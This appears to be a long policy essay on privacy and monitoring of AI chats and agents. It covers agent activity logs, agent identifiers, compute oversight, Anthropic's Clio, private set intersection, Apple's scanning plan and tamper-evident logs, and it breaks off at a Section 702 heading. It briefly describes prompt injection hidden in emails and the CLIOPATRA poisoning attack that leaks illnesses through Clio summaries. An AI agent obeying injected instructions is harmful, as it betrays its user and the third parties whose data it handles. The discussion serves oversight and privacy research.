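Whether an AI system could have a claim to privacy is an open philosophical question. On one view, privacy matters because surveillance can shame people, inhibit them or put them in someone else's power, and none of that can harm a system with no experiences. Others reply that nobody knows how to rule out that an AI system has experiences. Even a system with interests might not care who reads its reasoning. If the republican argument about domination applied to it, the most serious objection would probably be to its developer's power to alter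 or delete it at will, rather than to monitoring. The possibility that AI systems have a claim to privacy deserves study, but for now it seems too uncertain to justify leaving a faulty agent unmonitored.

### An agent that sorts an inbox

The stronger objection to complete monitoring concerns the people whose information the agent handles. Chan and colleagues write that if agents take over much of what people do, data about agents may be "tantamount to information about the users". That data will often include information about other people as well.

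For example, a teacher named Ana has an agent that sorts her inbox every morning. On Monday it reads 120 messages from 45 people, labels them, archives the ones that seem unimportant and drafts a few replies. The messages include a parent's note about a child's illness, a colleague's complaint about the head teacher and a letter from Ana's doctor.

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an agent's activity log includes all its inputs and outputs, and investigators benefit from having these for each component of the system. The table shows what different kinds of log could contain after that morning.

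| Kind of log | What it could contain | Whom it reveals something about |
|---|---|---|
| Times and status | When the agent ran and whether it finished | Ana, including her working hours |
| Actions | Which messages it moved, and where | Ana and the 45 senders |
| Inputs | The full text of 120 messages | Ana, the senders and anyone they mention, such as the sick child |
| Reasoning | Why the model thought a message mattered | The same people, including guesses that nobody wrote down |
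| Outputs | Labels and draft replies | Ana and the people she is answering |
| Memory | Facts saved for later use | Ana and her regular correspondents |
| Screenshots | Everything on the screen, including other windows | Potentially anyone |
| The email provider's log | When an agent opened the account | Ana |

Suppose the agent archives the doctor's letter and Ana misses an appointment. The first row of the table can't explain the mistake. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats timestamps and status records as insufficient without the content of inputs and results. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs three items out of several hundred: the doctor's letter, Ana's instructions and the agent's reasoning about the letter. The investigator can name these in advance, so a targeted query works for an agent's log much as it does for a person's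 account.

Other faults are harder to locate. The agent might have followed instructions hidden in a stranger's message, an attack called *prompt injection*, and any of the 120 messages could contain them. Software could search for text addressed to an agent and show the investigator only the messages that contain it, which would expose far less than reading the whole inbox. But a company that wants to find such attacks before anyone reports them has to scan every customer's messages, which means monitoring people.

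The company is also monitoring people who have no account with it. The parent who wrote to Ana took the ordinary risk that she would show the note to someone, but a company keeping searchable copies of the letters its customers receive creates a different risk. Abdalla reports a warning that users may not know how much information their agents can reach, and the senders know even less.

Agent logs would also make reverse searches less reliable. When police ask who typed a certain prompt, everyone on the list has at least typed it, but a list of people whose agents had handled a certain phrase would include some who had merely received it in an unwanted email.

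### Whose agent it is

The case for complete monitoring is strongest when a laboratory monitors its own agents, because it writes the instructions, owns most of the files and can tell its staff what it records. The logs will still contain employees' messages, as well as customers' conversations if an agent analyses them. Chan and colleagues think outsiders may particularly need information about internal agents at organisations that society depends on, such as banks and cloud computing companies.

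A company that runs agents for customers sees those customers' affairs, and many customers pay to prevent that. Chan and colleagues found that some cloud companies already offered business customers language models with no stored logs, while still checking for abuse as it happened. "No logs" was not always literal, since Google's version kept them for 72 hours.

Employers may also monitor how their staff use AI. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Microsoft's auditing service covers every interaction with its Copilot assistant. Microsoft also copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's logs for its workplace product keep users' prompts and the agent's responses. Illingworth knows of no proven case in which an employer disciplined someone for the contents of such records, but these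 employers still have dragnet capability over their staff.

Monitoring can also benefit the user. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a program that runs alongside an agent, compares what the agent does with the relevant privacy policies and warns the user of possible violations. Its developers had found no effective tool that let ordinary users check for such violations in real time.

Agents also deal with third parties, who haven't agreed to any terms. Ana can't accept a company's terms for her 45 correspondents, and the company can't easily ask them, because it would have to contact people it knows about only from her inbox. The company therefore needs a reason other than consent to keep their messages, such as a specific fault it is investigating. Third parties may also want monitoring of their own. A shop might reasonably want to know that software is placing an order, and who is responsible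 if the order is fraudulent.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for meeting these competing demands. Its three parts differ in how much they reveal and to whom.

An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's outputs that shows that they came from an agent, and sometimes which one. Its designers must decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it and how specific it is. The label could point to an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. A regulator could then start a query from a known event and trace it to one agent. If victims reported a financial scam, for example, the regulator could match the label on the transactions to a card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

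A permanent, unique label would let every shop and website recognise the same person's agent and link its visits. A label that only marked it as an agent would prevent that, but people scammed by an agent would have nobody to pursue. One compromise would be a label that only the company running the agent could trace to a user, and only for a stated reason.

*Real-time monitoring* means that software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause or block them. Chan and colleagues stress that it doesn't require stored logs, just as a messaging service can delete a harmful message without keeping everyone's chats. Without stored logs, a company has no records to search later, so this measure adds the least to dragnet capability. But it can catch only faults that software recognises immediately, such as an agent exceeding a spending limit or leaking sensitive information. It would miss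 the hiring agent's slow bias. Checking each agent separately also isn't enough when the harm comes from many agents acting together, for instance by raising prices in step. To detect that, the monitor has to combine information about different users.

Activity logs can reveal slow or collective harms, but only if a company keeps them for a long time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires. It adds that companies could keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, even if none has occurred. Doing so would help investigators, but it would also build up records of people before anyone had a specific reason to look at them.

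Chan and colleagues would limit access to logs in two ways. A reader might see only summary statistics, records without names, or records that identify people. The reader might also have access to every record, to the results of approved searches, or only to specified records for which they had given a compelling reason. Identifiable records under the strictest kind of access come very close to a targeted query.

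*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 to see how far companies had adopted this.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Stable technical identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |
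| Detailed traces of actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Summaries of reasoning without detailed traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |

Only four developers sent substantive comments, so some companies may do more than they have published. The agent that signed its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A website can use the signature to confirm that a request came from that product, without necessarily learning which customer sent it.

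Other companies, such as Perplexity, have resisted the comparison with bots. Perplexity argues that AI assistants work just like human ones when they fetch content for someone. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser, which can act on a user's behalf, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has a point about privacy, since people don't normally tell a shop that they have sent an assistant. But human assistants differ from AI ones in that they can be in only one shop at a time, and the shop can ask who they are.

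### Oversight through computing power

If someone downloads a model and runs it on rented chips, there may be no AI company keeping logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice the largest deployments because they use so much computing power. A cloud company could then ask the customer to show that it has suitable monitoring.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains how a cloud company might recognise AI training. The company would list the hardware arrangements that can train an advanced model efficiently, run known jobs on them and record how the machines behaved. It would use these records to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who rented such hardware would declare their intended use, and the company could compare the declaration with the machines' behaviour without reading the customers' data.

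This *workload classification* works well when customers cooperate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when customers spread training across several companies. Electricity use is a cruder signal. Training the language model BLOOM drew a steady 150 kilowatts, or about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, but a climate simulation can look much the same on a power meter.

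Chip-location checks have a different purpose, which is to detect whether someone has moved exported chips to a forbidden country. In one version, a server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives *t* seconds after the server sends the challenge, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

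| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Which account rented which machines, and for how long | What the machines computed |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting | What they run, or what they rent elsewhere |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | What the customer wants the model for |
| Power monitoring | Heavy, sustained use at a site | Whether the use is AI |
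| Chip-location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and for what |

These checks cover every large customer, without suspicion of any particular one, but they reveal little about each customer and would reveal nothing about Ana's inbox. That makes them much less intrusive than scanning everyone's conversations.

Monitoring would become more intrusive if governments wanted to know how customers use finished models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats it as an open question whether cloud companies could detect malicious cyberactivity from the high-level data they already collect. A large training run has a distinctive size, but a cyberattack and a legitimate security test might use the same machines in the same way. To tell them apart, the cloud company would probably have to look at what the model was reading and writing. Chan and colleagues also warn that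 cloud companies may infer sensitive facts about their customers. They add that, because a few companies dominate the market, monitoring those companies' users would amount to monitoring much of society.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Overseeing computing power can help only with dangers that require many chips. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers technologies that might require hardly any special equipment. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks humanity has so far avoided one by luck. In his "easy nukes" scenario, people can make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries.

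His argument for surveillance runs roughly as follows:

1. A future discovery might let one person destroy a city using materials that are available everywhere.
2. A few people would do it whatever the penalty. If they were one in a million, there would be about 8,000 of them worldwide.
3. Secrecy, control of materials and deterrence would not stop all of them.
4. Governments could stop them only by watching everyone closely enough to intervene during the preparations.
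5. Such a system would take years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead.
6. The risk of such a discovery is therefore a reason to build the system in advance, even if governments leave it mostly unused.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. This extends the scan, flag and review sequence that companies use for chats to everything people do. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

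He doesn't recommend building the system. He lists its dangers, including despotism and a timid, conformist culture, and doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He also admits that even a system on standby would do some of this harm. His argument still challenges the view that dragnet capability is always wrong, because in his scenario a government that waited for individual suspicion would lose its cities.

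However, the fourth step overstates what surveillance could do. A filter that detected 90% of would-be destroyers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag about eight million innocent people and miss 800 destroyers. If each of those 800 could destroy a city, the system would have failed. Surveillance could meet Bostrom's standard only if it almost never missed a destroyer, and no existing system for judging people's intentions comes close.

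Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Yet he also suggests that the system could pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, which would revive Bambauer's worry about near-perfect detection of minor offences. A government that had paid for everyone to wear a camera would find it hard to ignore the burglaries those cameras recorded.

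In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes supplementing Bostrom's policies with measures that require no mass surveillance. Bostrom treats inventions largely as random draws, but Ćirković thinks researchers could map how technologies depend on one another and identify the dangerous branches in advance. He also doubts that the number of would-be destroyers is fixed. Totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, so oppressive surveillance might increase that number.

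He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. Bostrom also estimates that even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, which suggests that a modest increase would not add much either.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more concerned about who would decide. They argue that humanity has no single set of interests, and that whoever defines the threat gains the power to act in everyone's name. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can lapse when it passes, but the risk of unknown inventions never passes. Halifax's general warrant was narrower, because it was limited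 to one issue of one newspaper.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously and asks whether a surveillance system could protect liberty. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it suppressed catastrophic risks and left people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems developed with little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. He doesn't yet explain how to build a provably beneficial system, and its guarantees would also have to bind whoever controlled it later.

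A narrower response is to monitor dangerous tools. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing agent identifiers on services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. That would involve far fewer people than the High-tech Panopticon, and it could work as long as mass destruction requires something unusual that a supplier can notice. Bostrom's argument applies if no such thing is required. He considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

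## Technical limits on what can be queried

No existing design meets Nielsen's standard of provably beneficial surveillance, but several make particular queries impossible or at least hard to hide. The strongest designs leave a company with nothing to search, and the weakest allow every query but record each one.

### Storing the data elsewhere

A company can't search records it doesn't hold. After moving Location History to users' devices in July 2025, Google told the U.S. Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

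The change prevents a reverse search but still allows a targeted one. Police who already suspect someone can get a warrant to search that person's phone, and may find the history on it. They can't ask Google which phones were near a credit union, because Google would have to search every phone to find out.

With the records off Google's servers, police lose a way to find unknown suspects, while users give up little, since the Court thought the storage location made no real difference to them. Google could undo the change with a software update that copied the records back.

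A chatbot company can't fully copy Google's approach, because large models run on the company's machines and the user's words have to reach them. It could keep the saved history on the user's device and receive only what it needs for each reply. Small models that run entirely on a phone give the company even less data, but they can't do as much.

### Deleting conversations quickly

If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, nobody can search its records in December for what a user typed in June. Officials with full access could still search every user's conversations, but only from the past month, which is about a twelfth of what they could search if the company kept records for a year.

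Deletion also destroys evidence of slow or repeated misuse. OpenAI could examine Van Rootselaar's second account after the Tumbler Ridge shooting only because it still had the records. A company can change its deletion schedule, and a court can override it, as Judge Wang did when she ordered OpenAI to preserve chats for the copyright case. The order couldn't bring back anything OpenAI had already erased. Past deletion is the only protection described here that nobody can reverse, provided the company has also cleared its backups.

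### Encryption and private processing

End-to-end encryption works well for messages between people because only the sender and recipient can read the text the company passes along. In a chatbot conversation, the recipient is a model running on the company's own computers. The company could encrypt the saved history with a key that exists only on the user's devices, so that it couldn't search that history later, but it could still read each message while the model was answering.

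*Private processing* is an attempt to prevent that too. Apple announced a version in 2024, called Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Meta announced one for WhatsApp in 2025. In outline, such a system works as follows:

1. The company runs the model on hardware designed to stop even its own administrators from reading the requests.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which software it is running.
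3. The user's device checks that statement against a public list of approved software, and encrypts the request so that only a machine on the list can open it.
4. The machine answers the request and then deletes it.

The company never has a readable copy of users' conversations, so it can't later find out who typed a certain prompt or review a worrying conversation, and its engineers find it harder to diagnose faults. The company could put a filter inside the protected machine and let only the alerts out. But the hardware guarantees only that the machine is running the published software, which could be written to report everyone who criticises the government.

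To widen the search, the company would have to publish new software, which outside researchers could inspect. This makes a secret change harder than on an ordinary server but still possible, because a company like Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. Users must trust the hardware too, and researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some commercial versions of it.

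### Clio: showing groups instead of people

A company can also keep readable conversations but show its staff only summaries of large groups. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this, so that it could study how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Extracting features.** A small model reads each conversation and records attributes such as its topic and language, with instructions to leave out private details. An ordinary program can count simpler things, such as the number of messages.
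2. **Clustering.** Software turns each topic summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them into a chosen number of clusters, placing each summary with the nearest cluster centre.
3. **Applying minimum group sizes.** Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
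5. **Checking privacy.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then groups the clusters into broader categories for analysts to browse. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter about damp in a flat on a named street. The first step might reduce this to "write a complaint to a landlord", and the analyst would see only a large cluster about housing disputes. An analyst using this version can't look up one person's chats or list everyone who complained about a landlord.

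To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%.

Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy by running Clio on 5,000 real conversations and having an automated auditor look for private information at each stage. The auditor found some in about 10% of the original conversations and 1.5% of the individual summaries, but in none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was a prompted model that had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. They acknowledge that failures at different stages could coincide.

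The minimum group sizes also hide rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, so the research version of Clio could not have singled out Van Rootselaar's account. But a government could easily afford to use Clio to sort a whole population's chats by topic. The researchers estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which would come to about $490,000 for a billion.

### The version that leads back to accounts

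For safety work, Anthropic uses Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company discloses this in a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, and says that only a small number of authorised employees can see those results.

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a cluster titled "incite hateful behavior". Staff can identify and review the accounts behind such a cluster. This method uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have missed the scheme.

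Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics, voting and democratic participation, and then ran Clio on them. Most were harmless, such as questions about how the political system works. Some clusters led to further runs, limited human review and the removal of accounts, mostly for campaigning tasks that Anthropic's rules forbid. The company had a legitimate purpose, but the search started from a political subject and covered people nobody suspected of anything.

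Anthropic has also used Clio to find harmless conversations that its other filters were wrongly flagging, including requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action against users solely because of a Clio result. It also excludes some accounts even from the safety version, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

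Clio's protections are much stronger against a curious analyst than against Anthropic, because Anthropic decides which version to run. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that someone could misuse such a system, and they rely on access controls and retention limits to prevent this. The research version doesn't support analysis by location.

### Outside researchers and an outside attack

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders choose some of the questions put to the system, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only the categories and totals.

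Anthropic found the process slow and expensive. Mistakes were also hard to catch because nobody could compare a category with the conversations in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withdrew one set of Oxford's results because it suspected a badly worded question had made them misleading. It also warns that if a question requires Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where hardly anything is wrong. A company that uses a model to look for "concerning" chats could easily make the same mistake.

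Anthropic asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the results. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit. It identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report less reassuring results in *CLIOPATRA*. They tested their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed into a public collection of chats. Someone who knew a little about a person and could add conversations to the collection could sometimes make the published summaries reveal that person's illness. This became much rarer as the collection grew, but still happened occasionally with 100,000 conversations.

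Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards and draws a random sample from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know about a study in advance. Any one study probably poses little risk to an ordinary user. But the Imperial team looked for leaks in existing results, so its work doesn't show what someone could do by interfering with the next study.

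Annamalai and colleagues want a formal guarantee instead of layers of instructions to models, and name Urania as a system with one. Tamkin and colleagues had found it difficult to apply guarantees such as differential privacy to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions. Less detailed descriptions would be easier to protect but would give researchers less information.

### Finding a match without revealing the lists

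Police investigating a crime usually need to identify someone, so group summaries are of little use to them. *Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others.

Suppose two shops were burgled, and two phone companies want to know which phone was near both. Company A's list contains phones 4, 7 and 9, and company B's contains 7 and 10. Company A picks the secret key 3 and company B picks 5. To encrypt a number, a company raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Each company encrypts its list and sends it to the other, which encrypts it again with its own key.

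| List | Phone | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| A | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 19 | 5 |

The order of the keys makes no difference, because (*x*³)⁵ and (*x*⁵)³ both equal *x*¹⁵. Phone 7 becomes 14 on both lists, so the companies learn that they share it. Each company also learns how long the other's list is, but not which other phones are on it. With numbers this small, anyone could try every key and work backwards, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

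Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed "intersection warrants" based on this idea. Their example was an FBI investigation of a series of bank robberies. Agents obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed, and found that one phone had been near all three. Its owner was one of the robbers, but the FBI had also collected the numbers of about 150,000 other people. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* likens this to a retroactive "stop and frisk" and asks whether the public should trust agents to delete the other numbers.

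Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, explain how an intersection warrant would avoid this. The phone records sit in a repository under several layers of encryption, and a different government agency holds the key to each layer. The encryption uses random numbers, so the same phone looks different each time it appears and nobody can compare the stored lists.

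To carry out a warrant, each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary one of the kind in the table. Once all have done so, a phone that appears on several lists looks the same on each, so the agencies can count the phones common to all the lists before they know whose they are. If there are far more than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key so that nobody learns any identities. Otherwise, the agencies decrypt only the matches.

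A warrant that requires the number of matches to be disclosed before any names, like the one suggested earlier for prompts, therefore doesn't have to rely on the police to comply. For 150,000 records, the improved version took only 10.5 minutes, compared with almost two hours for the original.

Segal and colleagues also applied the idea to searches through chains of phone contacts, which had given the NSA many innocent people's records. Under their design, investigators would receive the phone numbers in encrypted form and could identify only people whose numbers also appeared in another set, such as those of phones near a crime scene.

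The design has limits. The phone companies still hold the original records, and the agencies could agree to decrypt more than they should. A courier who happened to visit all three banks would also match. The method only matches identical entries, so it can't search for people whose conversations seem dangerous.

Encryption would also add less to the OpenAI warrant than it might seem. Police could have asked for accounts that contained both the Sherlock Holmes question and the "Y.M.C.A." poem, and OpenAI could have found them by comparing the two lists it already held. Segal and colleagues make a similar point about social networks, noting that a provider that knows the whole network can work out the chain of contacts without their protocol. Encryption is most useful when several organisations hold the records, or when no one trusts the organisation that holds them all.

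### Apple's threshold and the control of the list

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded from customers' devices to iCloud against fingerprints of known child abuse images. The device would do the matching without learning the result. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains that Apple used a threshold version of private set intersection, which reveals the matches to Apple only when there are enough of them. Apple set the initial threshold at 30 images, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). An employee would review the matches once they passed that threshold.

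The threshold makes false flags much less likely. Suppose someone has 100,000 innocent photos and the software wrongly matches one photo in a million. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 9.5%, and the chance of 30 or more is less than one in 10⁶⁰. The errors may not be fully independent, since people take many nearly identical pictures, but the improvement would still be very large. But Apple would miss anyone with fewer than 30 known images, as well as all new material. Customers could also avoid the scan by turning off iCloud backup for their photos.

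Cryptographers mostly accepted Apple's claims about what the matching would hide, but they worried about the list of images, since whoever controls it decides what the system searches for. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked in *Bugs in our Pockets* who would supply the list and what would stop them from adding lawful images that a government disliked. They concluded that "only policy decisions" would limit the system to illegal images, and that a software update could extend it to text or video.

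Apple planned to use only image fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions, so that one government could not add an image through its own organisation. Two governments might still have cooperated, and Apple could have changed the rule.

Abelson and colleagues also objected to where the scan took place. Scanning on a company's server covers what people send there, but scanning software on a phone could eventually reach everything stored on it. They called scanning on the phone "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". That description fits the number of people scanned better than it fits what Apple would have seen, because Apple would have seen no photos from nearly all of them. Apple postponed the system and later scrapped it, according to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*.

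### Budgets and split keys

A company can enforce a query budget by putting software between its staff and the records. The software keeps a running total of how much the queries might reveal and refuses any query that would push the total over the cap. This works only if staff have no other way to reach the data and cannot reset the total.

Knowing the total can let a reader work out a hidden category. Anthropic's system hides small categories, but the paper's appendix describes a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining user must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. Each study uses its own random sample, which makes results hard to combine across studies, and Anthropic says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies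 on the same sample.

Even a strict budget gives little protection if the operator keeps renewing it. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues found that the differential privacy system on Apple's Mac computers allowed a total privacy loss of up to 16 and renewed that allowance every day. Adding up the daily losses, the total could reach 480 in a month, at which point the mathematical guarantee is worthless.

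A simpler budget limits how many accounts staff may open. If 20 reviewers may each open 50 accounts a day and work 250 days a year, they can read 250,000 accounts a year, and would need 2,000 years to read all the accounts on a service with 500 million users. The cap prevents staff from reading everyone's chats, but it doesn't protect a reviewer's former partner, whose account counts as only one of that day's 50. Reviewers can also reach the cap during a real emergency, so someone at the company needs the power to raise it, and that person could also raise it for bad reasons.

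Splitting a key among several people can stop any one of them from acting alone. Suppose the key to some records is the digit 7. A company could give three people one digit each, such as 4, 9 and 4, so that the sum ends in 7. Two of them couldn't work out the key together, because the missing digit could make it anything from 0 to 9. A court, a police force and an outside privacy body could each hold a share of a real key, so that any of them could block a search.

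Splitting a key among several holders and requiring every share delays access, and the records may become unreadable if one holder loses a share. Some systems therefore require only two of three shares, which makes them more reliable but means no single holder can block access. In either case, enough holders acting together can open anything the key protects.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

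The weakest limit is a *tamper-evident log*, which allows queries but makes them hard to hide. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Outsiders need their own copy of a recent fingerprint, or the operator could rewrite the whole log undetected.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) proposes such a system for American court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Courts often keep these orders secret so that suspects don't find out, and sometimes forget to unseal them, so the public knows little about how the process works. In 2016 Google reported 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts, but it published those figures voluntarily.

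Under the proposal, judges, police and companies would all post to a public log that anyone could read and nobody could edit:

1. A judge who signs an order posts a *commitment* to it. This is like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the order inside, but the judge can't later swap it for a different one. The judge also posts the date when the order should become public.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send to the company, together with a *zero-knowledge argument*, a mathematical proof that the request matches an order without revealing what either contains.
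3. The company posts a similar proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, a forged order would have had no matching log entry from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof. The company could still have handed over the data, but it could have checked the log first.

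The courts could also publish totals without collecting every judge's records in one place. Each judge would split a figure, such as the number of orders sent to Google, into 12 shares and send one to each regional appeals court. Together the appeals courts could calculate the national total without seeing any judge's figure.

Even a sealed entry can reveal information. In an area with little crime, a gang might notice from the entry that the local judge had just approved some surveillance. Judges could post less information to avoid this, but the public would then learn less too.

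Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology can't force people to log what they actually do. A company can report the police if they send it a different request from the one they logged, but if the police and the company cooperate, they can log nothing at all. The best remaining check is for a judge to ask to see the log entries when the police use the data as evidence, which doesn't help if the police never bring a case.

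This is a serious problem when an AI company monitors its own users, because the company both makes the query and supplies the data, so no second party would notice a missing entry. Software could write the log automatically, but the company controls the software. Combining the log with a split key would be a stronger safeguard. An outside body would then have to take part each time staff opened a conversation, and it could keep its own count.

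### Structured transparency

No single tool covers everything that can go wrong with a query. *Structured transparency*, a framework that Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set out in 2020, divides the problem into five parts. The aim is to let people use information for an agreed purpose without being able to use it for others. Applied to the OpenAI warrant, the parts would look like this:

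| Part | What it would mean for the warrant | A tool that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Police see no chats from accounts that don't match | Private set intersection |
| Output privacy | The answer identifies an account without revealing its other conversations | A limit on what the query returns |
| Input verification | Police can confirm that OpenAI searched genuine records | Digital signatures on stored chats |
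| Output verification | The judge can confirm that OpenAI searched for the exact prompts in the warrant | Zero-knowledge arguments |
| Flow governance | Neither OpenAI nor the police can widen the search alone | Split keys |

The framework helps show what a design leaves out. Apple's matching system offered strong input privacy, but its critics were asking about flow governance. Kerr's filter test has a similar gap, since it measures what a filter currently exposes but doesn't cover who can change the filter later.

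Flow governance is hardest to provide when one company holds the data, writes the filter and runs the query. Most of the designs here restrain outsiders or junior staff much better than they restrain that company. Anthropic's privacy audit covered what a stranger could learn from published results, and its threat model expressly excludes the company's internal use of the system. Giving an outside body a share of the key would help limit the company's access to stored conversations. But unless the company also processes requests privately, it can read each message as it arrives and could keep a copy before encrypting it.

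## Procedural limits on who may query and why

An AI company can often bypass its own technical safeguards, so users also depend on rules about who may search their conversations, for what reasons and with whose permission. Government agencies have worked under such rules for years, and the public record shows where some of those rules failed.

| Control | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Written reason before a query | Someone searches first and thinks of a justification after seeing the results |
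| Outside approval at each widening step | An investigator who wants more data decides alone whether to take it |
| Graduated suspicion | Weak grounds for a brief look open a person's whole history |
| Separating those who scan from those who identify | Staff look up people they know, or let a name affect their judgment |
| Minimisation | Irrelevant private details stay on file and circulate |
| Limits on reuse | Records collected for one purpose end up serving another |
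| Notice and appeal | The person affected never finds out and can't correct a mistake |
| Published counts | Outsiders can't tell whether searches are rare or routine |

Graduated suspicion means that a more intrusive search needs stronger evidence. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), for example, American police need only *reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard than probable cause, to stop someone briefly, but they need probable cause to make an arrest. In *Mass Seizure and Mass Search*, the law professor Gregory Brazeal proposes applying both standards to digital records. Police often need some records before they have probable cause, and Brazeal argues that the realistic alternative to a lower standard is no constitutional limit at all. A program that scans everyone can't meet even the lower standard, so he would have courts judge such programs as a whole, as the Supreme Court judged the roadside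 checkpoint in *Lidster*.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

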